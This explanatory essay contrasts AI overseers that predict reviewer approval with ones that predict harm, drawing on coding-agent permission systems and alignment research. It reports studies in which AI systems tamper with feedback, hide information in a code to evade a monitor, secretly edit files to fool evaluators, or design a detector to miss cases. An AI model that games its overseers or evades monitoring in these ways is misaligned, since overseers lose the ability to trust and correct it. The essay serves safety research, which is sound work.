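# Predicting What Overseers Will Approve Versus Predicting What Is Actually Harmful

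## What does it mean to predict approval, and what does it mean to predict harm?

AI systems now write software, answer questions and sort social media posts faster than people can check the results. Developers therefore add an overseer, a person or model that decides whether an action or output goes ahead. A model overseer has often learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so it estimates whether a reviewer would approve. This is a different question from whether the action would cause harm, but the two are easy to confuse because they usually have the same answer.

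In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software for a user) to free up space in the company's cloud storage. The agent finds a folder named "tmp" and asks permission to empty it. Programmers use that name for temporary files, so the developer glances at the request and approves it. But another team has been saving its nightly results there for months and has no other copy.

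Here, approval means the reviewer's recorded decision to accept, whether or not the reviewer thought about it. Harm means damage that an action causes or can be expected to cause, regardless of what any reviewer thought of it. Small changes to the story can produce both, neither, or either one without the other.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | The folder holds only leftovers. The developer approves and nobody notices. | Another team depends on the folder. The developer approves and the results are gone. |
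| **Refused** | The folder holds only leftovers. The developer is nervous about deletions and refuses, which wastes a few minutes. | The developer asks around, learns about the other team and refuses. The results survive. |

The problem is that the two cells in the top row look identical in the log of decisions. Both have the same command, the same folder name and the same decision, "approved", so a model that learns only from the log can't tell them apart.

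The story is invented, but it illustrates a real type of mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, lists honest mistakes about how far an action reaches among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. For example, the agent might assume a resource is only for testing when other people share it.

### The two targets

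An approval predictor is a model that developers train or instruct to estimate

P(approve | what the reviewer sees),

the probability of approval given the information in front of the reviewer. A harm predictor estimates the probability and severity of bad consequences, and its target is

P(harm | what is true of the world).

The information a probability is conditioned on matters as much as the event it predicts. Suppose that 97 in 100 developers would approve emptying a folder called "tmp". That figure is the same whether or not another team uses the folder, because nothing on the developer's screen changes. But the probability of harm rises from near zero to near one if another team uses it.

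The second expression is an ideal, because nobody knows everything that is true of the world. A working harm predictor has to rely on the facts it can get, such as a record of who last opened the folder. It is still a harm predictor because the consequences, rather than a reviewer's opinion, determine whether it was right.

Better information would not turn an approval predictor into a harm predictor. Suppose the predictor has the access records, which show the other team's nightly visits, and the developer does not. The correct prediction is still "approve", since the developer still sees only a folder name. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this point with a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people judge from a camera feed whether the diamond is safe. They then train a second component to answer questions about the vault.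 It could learn to report what the AI's own model of the situation implies, which is what the people *should* believe (a "direct translator"), or to work out what they *would* believe after watching the video (a "human simulator"). Both fit the labels equally well as long as the people label every training example correctly, but if they ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

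Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let *s* be what actually happened, *G(s)* its true value, and *o* the part that the evaluator observed. The evaluator forms a belief *B(s′ | o)* about what might have happened and judges by the average value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = the expected value of G(s′), with s′ drawn from B(s′ | o).

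The developers want training to recover *G*, but standard training on the evaluator's preferences recovers *G_obs*, up to a constant, if there are enough comparisons and each course of events always produces the same observation. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G_obs* exceeds *G*, or zero if *G_obs* is not larger. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software can send error messages to a place where the user will never read them. A user who assumes the installation worked because no errors appeared will then rate a hidden failure above a visible one.

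AI overseers can also have limited information. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send permission requests to a second AI agent for review. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for that feature, the reviewing agent gets a compact transcript and the exact request. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does. Whether it would find out about the nightly results depends on whether the transcript mentions them.

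A harm predictor needs to estimate both how likely a bad outcome is and how severe it would be. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible outcomes. Suppose that 2 in 100 folders called "tmp" contain something that matters to somebody, and that rebuilding the contents takes 200 hours of work. Emptying one then has an expected loss of 4 hours. A command that fails half the time and wastes ten minutes when it does has an expected loss of only 5 minutes, although it is far more likely to go wrong. A reviewer who asks only "will this probably be fine?" would wrongly judge the command to be the worse of the two. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act does not say how to combine them, and multiplication is just the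 simplest way.

### How a model learns from reviewers

Training on reviewers' decisions takes three steps. Developers first collect labels: this request approved, that one refused, or this answer better than that one. They then fit a model to the labels, adjusting it until its outputs match them as closely as possible. Under the usual scoring rules for probabilities, the best possible score goes to a model that outputs the reviewers' actual approval rate for each kind of request. Finally they put the model to work, to block actions, allow them or reward them. (In proposals for "approval-directed" agents, the prediction also picks the action.)

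The fitted model is commonly either a classifier or a reward model. A classifier sorts items into those to allow and those to block, and the dividing line is called its decision boundary. Developers might set that boundary to allow every request with a predicted approval above 0.9. A reward model gives each output a score, and developers use the scores to train another model.

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on human judgments or on a reward model fitted to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it, and the reward the model receives in training. The reward imitates the rating, and the rating is at best a good guide to correctness, so errors can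 enter independently at either step.

Human labels contain both random and systematic errors. Random errors, such as a tired reviewer hitting the wrong button, tend to average out with enough data. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of item across reviewers, so more data doesn't remove them. If nearly all reviewers assume that "tmp" means disposable, training on a thousand more of their labels will reinforce that assumption in the model's predictions.

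A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Calibration is specific to the event being predicted, so a model can be perfectly calibrated about approval and still be poorly calibrated about harm. The false-negative rate is the share of truly harmful items that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Moving the decision boundary generally lowers one rate and raises the other. If the same hurried reviewers who give approval also decide which test items were truly harmful, the false-negative rate measures only agreement with them.

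### Three things called approval

"What a reviewer would approve" can mean at least three things: what the reviewer approves without thinking, what they approve after careful consideration, and what they would approve if fully informed.

People often approve requests reflexively when the requests are frequent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval, since most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which is stronger evidence because it shows they are capable of objecting. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

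People's own accounts suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate since respondents were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

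Considered approval takes time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) call a judgment fast if it comes easily and takes about 30 seconds or less, and slow if it may involve careful reasoning, research or discussion with others. They had volunteers judge politicians' claims after 30 seconds, then again after several more minutes with a search engine. They also gave them estimation puzzles with shorter time limits. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate, though by less than they had expected. Thinking longer helps, but a developer can't learn who uses a folder just by thinking about the word "tmp".

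The remaining sense is informed approval, which is what the reviewer would say if they knew all the relevant facts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, which an AI system could infer from a person's behaviour, from informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and informed. If the developer had known about the nightly results, they would almost certainly have said no because of the harm. Predicting approval in this sense comes close to judging harm.

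Predicting what a fully informed overseer would approve is still not the same as predicting harm. Gabriel points out, following Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including aims that hurt oneself or others. A developer who knew everything and had a grudge against the other team might still approve an action that harms them. An informed reviewer can also refuse a harmless action because it is slow, ugly or expensive.

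The larger difficulty is that hardly anybody has labels of this kind, largely because they are expensive. In an example from Evans and colleagues, finding the errors in one video lecture takes five hours of fact-checking. Nobody will pay for millions of such labels, whereas websites collect quick reactions almost for free. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on the preferences suggested by people's choices, or "clicks", and that these preferences can be misinformed or harmful. Training data therefore consist mostly of reflexive approvals, with some considered ones. A model fitted to them may well predict the next click accurately, but that is not enough to show that its output is "what the reviewer would want".

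### Harm expected and harm that happened

Harm needs a similar distinction, between expected and realised harm. Suppose the developer checks the access records, finds that nobody has opened the folder for eleven months, asks in the company chat, gets no reply and approves the deletion. A month later the accounts department looks for the files, which it uses once a year. The realised harm is large, but the expected harm was small and the approval was reasonable. Conversely, carelessly deleting another team's results does little damage if a forgotten backup exists, even though the expected harm was large.

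An overseer has to decide beforehand, so it can only act on expected harm. But if expected harm means whatever the reviewer expects on the spot, predicting harm becomes the same as predicting approval. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI advisers, distinguishes foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects right after talking to the AI, based on beliefs that the AI's answers may have influenced. For hindsight value, the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing a real or simulated outcome. For example, a shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation, but much less so when the television arrives without the promised resolution.

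Outcomes have drawbacks as labels too. A single outcome depends partly on luck, so it takes many similar cases to show that an action was too risky. Outcomes also exist only for actions that somebody allowed, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If the developer refuses to empty the folder, nobody finds out what emptying it would have done.

### Authorisation

Predicting approval or harm does not establish whether an action is authorised, meaning that the affected person actually gave permission for that particular action. If a company orders an agent to delete the company's own customer database, the deletion is authorised but very harmful. An agent that uses a password it happened to find, and does nothing bad with it, is still acting without authorisation even though it causes no harm.

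Builders of permission systems now treat whether the user authorised an action as separate from how harmful it is. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's reviewer approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. When Anthropic re-graded coding sessions that its safety checks had flagged, it used two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

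In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own classifier, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether something the user had said covered it. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) does not mention force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and "free up some space" does not mention "tmp".

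In the invented case, even a clear instruction from the developer would leave a gap between approval and harm, because the results belong to another team, which nobody asked. Anthropic covers some such situations with a default rule that blocks changes to shared resources the agent did not create. The rule helps only if the classifier's input indicates that the folder is shared.

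## Why build an overseer that predicts approval at all?

Developers build overseers that predict approval partly because approval labels are easy to collect, even though approval and harm can easily differ, as they do with a folder called "tmp". Some researchers also argue that approval is the safer target even when something else is available.

### An agent that does what its overseer would rate highest

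In the 2014 Arbital essay *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

If Arthur contained a system that could answer questions in plain English, we might ask it how Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action was. This standard is demanding because it requires approval that is considered and, since Hugh is assumed to understand the situation, largely informed. The case for predicting approval is strongest when approval is defined this way.

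Christiano admits at the outset that Arthur's decisions can only be as good as the weaker judge's, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, his overseer. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, when he should play the ones that actually are, so he wouldn't make a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh couldn't see the point of it.

Hugh might still want Arthur, because the ratings are hypothetical. Hugh can be on the beach while Arthur predicts how he would rate each decision if he spent hours on it, with assistants and powerful computers. The ratings can also cover much smaller decisions. In chess, Hugh's predicted ratings could guide which lines of play the program explores, rather than its final move, and billions of sensible small choices might add up to better chess than he could play himself. He could also use one agent to help him oversee a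 more capable successor.

Such an agent is appealing largely because of how it fails. According to the Arbital essay, if Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur would do lacklustre work and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a badly specified goal would instead work against its user and have a motive to hide the problem. Arthur still isn't necessarily safe, since lacklustre work can do damage. If Arthur correctly predicts that a careless Hugh would approve of emptying the "tmp" folder, Arthur will empty it.

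The proposal also avoids locking in early mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, but Arthur will change its own design, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. Nobody has to write down everything that people value, either. Hugh only has to judge the next action when the situation arises, whereas an overseer who judged outcomes directly might in principle have to evaluate the whole future of the universe.

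Christiano expects rough predictions of approval to be good enough for the worst cases. A second essay on Arbital points out that an agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. With many slightly wrong models of a person, the agent would still ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that a predictor might instead learn that people approve of whatever maximises some "utility", get the utility slightly wrong, and kill the users as a result. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would endorse, so they disagree about how hard it is for a machine to recognise that the prediction is bad.

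Hugh's rating scale also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. These ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9 and Arthur doesn't drive across. An approval predictor can therefore account for severity only if the ratings express it, which a plain "approve" or "refuse" does not.

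### Searching for an action that fools the overseer

Readers of the 2014 essay raised an obvious objection. One imagined a computer that could simulate Hugh perfectly. For each possible action, a fresh copy of Hugh reads a description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. If the computer searches through enough actions, the one Hugh rates highest will be one whose description brainwashes him into turning the dial all the way up.

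Christiano replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and that searching over single actions leaves less opportunity to persuade him than searching over long sequences. He also wanted the search itself to be approval-directed. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own ratings. Another reader doubted that this did more than move the errors down a level. Christiano conceded that even an unintelligent proposer will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough.

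Ryan Carey similarly argued in a comment on Arbital that actions close to those a person might ordinarily take are probably fine, but an agent that optimises over all possible actions will find strange ones with high scores. The danger grows with the amount of search, so it is much smaller when a permission check rates one proposed command than when an agent trains against the same check for weeks.

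*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) restates the hopeful case for using approval, following Abram Demski. A plan to brainwash the overseer would please the overseer afterwards, but the overseer judges it beforehand and gives it a low score. Demski saw two difficulties. No human can inspect billions of plans, so a learned substitute has to do it, and the substitute may judge plans differently from the person. The substitute also knows no more than the person does, so it can't judge a plan in physics that the person wouldn't understand. Byrnes thinks the arrangement is possible, and his evidence is that people who take pride in their honesty won't trick someone they admire into thinking them honest. He does not claim to know whether it leads to safe AI.

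### Decoupled approval

An agent might also interfere with the real Hugh's ratings. In an example from another of Christiano's replies, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that compares the two ratings picks Y, because the inflation affects both equally. An agent that learns by trial and error might instead try X, receive an inflated score and learn to repeat X.

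Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to restore the fair comparison. At each step of training:

1. In situation *s*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy (its current rule for choosing actions). It will carry out one, *a*, and ask about the other, *k*.
2. It carries out *a*, which may disturb whatever delivers the feedback.
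3. The overseer rates *k*. The agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where δ is the overseer's true rating and *c* is the distortion that results from *a*.
4. The agent adjusts the probability of *k* in proportion to the number it received.

In ordinary training *k* and *a* are the same action, so an action that inflates the score also gets the credit. With separate draws, the distortion is unrelated to *k* and cancels on average:

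E[*c* · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = 0.

Here π is the policy, and ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes *k* more likely. Its average over the policy's own choices is always zero.

The researchers tested this in a 3D game where agents collect apples. The game stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing the blocks. They ran the approval methods with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

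| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Mean score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

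Judging by the last row, an agent with nothing to gain from tampering still disturbs the blocks in about 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent did no worse. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. An approval rating already includes an action's later consequences, so the agent optimises one step at a time and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The detector backfired because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

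The approval in this experiment came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far more accurate than a tired developer's would be. Training took roughly 100 million steps, too many for a human to rate. The proof also assumes that a distortion affects all ratings equally. This assumption fails when an action raises only its own rating, and Uesato and colleagues think it is too strong for many real settings. Decoupling also doesn't correct the overseer's own mistakes.

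### Judging plans by foresight

Approval can also protect against tricks that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step *i* to maximise the expected total of present and future rewards,

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …,

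where γ discounts later rewards. If a strange early move leads to a high score later, training reinforces the early move, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. MONA maximises only

r_i^I + r_i^A,

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

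The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both exactly the same feedback. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good to improve. The dataset had 1,149 problems, 500 of them held out for evaluation, and the researchers trained each method ten times. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but MONA's code did better on good tests that the model had never seen.

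In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Over five runs, the model given ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap had no effect on it.

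The monitor mattered less than this suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training for outcomes can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes one.

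The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera and push in both boxes for double the reward, but an agent that optimised one step at a time did not. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, they could still find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

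A further test on the loan task is the most relevant to the choice between approval and harm. Instead of asking a model whether each rewritten application looked good, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. Although this replaced an opinion with a consequence, the hidden code came back, because the agent learned to slant its summaries in ways that influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens when somebody carries it out. They disagree with Liang and colleagues, who want evaluators to see outcomes before judging. A prediction market could also reintroduce the problem, because traders might notice the hidden code, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the application without knowing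 why.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The model in the programming task could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, and an agent can still mislead its rater about the action being rated (experiments with reward models show that training for approval readily produces this). MONA also rules out good actions whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance probably wouldn't have rewarded it. Still, the agent need not be worse than its overseer. The MONA paper proves that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and advises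 better monitoring first.

The points above concern using approval to train agents. They give less support to using approval as a permission check on an agent that has finished training, because that agent is no longer learning to exploit the check.

### A model of a judge can beat the judge

An older argument for predicting approval comes from psychology. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses of 861 patients. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases, and the average correlation with the true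 diagnosis was .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists.

A formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored or ill may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, while the formula always gives it the same rating. Replacing the judge with such a formula became known as judgmental bootstrapping. An approval predictor could improve on its reviewers in the same way, since fatigue wouldn't affect its ratings.

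But it leaves systematic error untouched. Suppose a reviewer's estimate of harm is *h* + *b* + *e*, where *h* is the true value, *b* the systematic error and *e* the random error, with mean zero and variance σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

With *b* = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, this is 0.13 for one estimate and about 0.041 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.04, however many estimates the developers collect.

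Goldberg's data are consistent with this. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to .35. A model of the average did no better (.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A formula fitted directly to the true diagnoses, using the same 11 scores, reached .46. Goldberg also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions.

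In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes later showed that the benefit comes less from the judges' wisdom than it seems. He compared judges and models of judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each score counted in the right direction. The figures are correlations with the true values.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
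|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of shapes in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights learned from the judges, and equal weights did better every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did. For an AI overseer, this suggests asking reviewers what they noticed as well as whether they approve.

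Goldberg recommended modelling judges only when outcome data are missing. When they exist, he thought it better to fit the model to the outcomes.

### Available labels and personal decisions

Often the data are missing. A university might want to admit students who will flourish professionally, but Dawes notes that nobody could measure this until at least 20 years after they finished their doctorates. A coding agent's overseer has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Each permission request produces an approval label within seconds, while evidence of harm may take months to appear or never reach the developers. (Outcome data have other costs too, which matter for training an overseer on consequences.)

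Christiano gives the example of a function he had written, which used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, and to ask him when it was unsure. This would have been easier than working out in general when each method is better. He also observes that the world contains much more data about cause and effect than about what users approve of, so the advantage of predicting approval depends on the task.

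Some decisions also belong to the person concerned. A developer who wants to delete their own unfinished project may lose something of value, but that is their choice. If they refuse a harmless change because they dislike the style, the agent should leave the code alone. If a harm predictor had the final say, it would wrongly block the deletion and allow the change, while an approval predictor could get both cases right. This argument does not apply to the nightly results, which belong to another team.

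When a decision belongs to someone, predicting their answer is a poor substitute for asking them. Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, an AI should sometimes have to consult its actual overseer even if it already knows what the overseer wants. That way, it will also ask when it thinks it knows but doesn't.

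## When does a confident prediction of approval hide real danger?

An overseer that consults a person only when it is unsure will never ask about actions it confidently expects that person to approve. This is dangerous when those actions are harmful, which a high approval score doesn't rule out.

Suppose an approval predictor gives each of 5,000 proposed actions a score of 0.98, and reviewers then approve 4,900 of them, or 98%, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 40 of the approved actions are harmful. If a normal action gains 1 unit and a harmful one loses 500, the expected loss is 40 × 500 / 5,000 = 4 units per action, while the expected gain is at most 1. These actions therefore need further checks, even though approval is nearly certain.

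With these figures, letting actions through is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 501 (about 0.2%) are harmful. The developers can't tell from the approval score whether the harm rate is below that threshold, because the predictor would be just as well calibrated whether none or all of the 4,900 approved actions were harmful.

The further check also has to be of a different kind, because the same people looking at the same screens again will probably approve the same 40 actions. A check that used other information and caught half of the harmful actions would save 2 units per action, so it would be worth having if running it took less than 2 units per action and it didn't block too many harmless actions.

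### How harmful actions come to look safe

A reviewer's label reflects what the reviewer believes, and often the reviewer can't see the fact that matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was grasping it and gave positive feedback. A reviewer can also have all the facts and not understand them, as when a long piece of code contains a subtle security hole.

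Harm can also come after the approval, or fall on someone other than the reviewer. Suppose a developer approves a change that deletes security logs after a week instead of a year. Storage costs go down and everybody is happy. Eight months later, the security team discovers an old break-in and can't work out what the intruder took. By then the approval is already in the training data, and probably nobody will change it.

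A more worrying possibility is that something has made the output look good, since selecting for approval also favours outputs that reviewers overrate. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model secretly edited a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose job was to build a detector for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The model wrote plausible instructions for the detector but deliberately designed them to miss subtle cases.

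A harmful action can get a high score without anyone gaming the predictor, because it resembles many safe ones. A predictor scores an action by the features it shares with past actions. Suppose a coding agent asks to install a malicious software package whose name is one letter away from that of a popular library. Reviewers have approved thousands of installations that looked almost the same, so the predictor gives this one the same score. The reviewer may also mistake it for a safe installation because it looks like the others.

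Reviewers don't yet know what can go wrong in a situation that is new to them. The first time an agent asks to pass its access keys to another agent, a developer may treat this like any other request to share a file. The predictor has no labels for this kind of request, so its score depends on which old requests the new one resembles.

Finally, the harm may be rare and severe. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 actions of a certain type destroys something worth 100,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units per action, but someone who reviews 5,000 of these actions has about a 61% chance of never seeing a bad one. A reviewer who had seen none would think, based on experience, that it was sensible to approve them all.

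Several of these conditions can hold at once. In the "tmp" folder example, there is a fact the developer can't see, the folder resembles many harmless ones, and another team bears the loss.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A better measure of uncertainty won't necessarily pick out the 40 harmful actions. A common method is to train several models, known as an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But if all the models learn from the same approvals, their agreement shows only that the labels clearly support one prediction. If reviewers consistently approve a certain kind of harmful action, every model should learn to predict approval for it, and collecting more labels will make them more confident.

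Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of a language model that had been trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles therefore did better than single reward models, and ensembles with varied pretraining did best, which is an advantage in situations that are new to the models.

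Combining reward models in an ensemble didn't help with errors that all the members shared. In one case, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Language models trained against the ensembles exploited such errors. Their summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Combining models provably reduces reward hacking if their errors are unbiased, but it can't remove errors they share.

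Developers could instead use AI judges from different companies, which have not all learned from one set of approvals. But these judges also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges supplied about as much independent evidence as 3.5.

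Stronger models had more errors in common. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their effective size as a panel was only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five of the weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

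In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. No voting rule could recover the right answer on those 51 items, because no judge had given it.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. For an approval predictor, those answers would have to come from a source other than the usual approvals, which would contain the same mistakes.

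### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problems described so far arise when reviewers approve harmful actions. The diamond-in-the-vault thought experiment, from Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, suggests that a model might learn the wrong target even if every training label is correct.

The AI that guards the diamond uses a predictor that takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for plans whose footage they will like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the footage. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. People would confidently approve of all three, and a confident prediction of their approval would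 be justified.

The predictor seems to contain the facts that people are missing. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Getting the reporter to answer based on what the predictor represents is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

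People can supply training answers only in cases they understand. For example, they could have a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. They hope a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something people can't detect.

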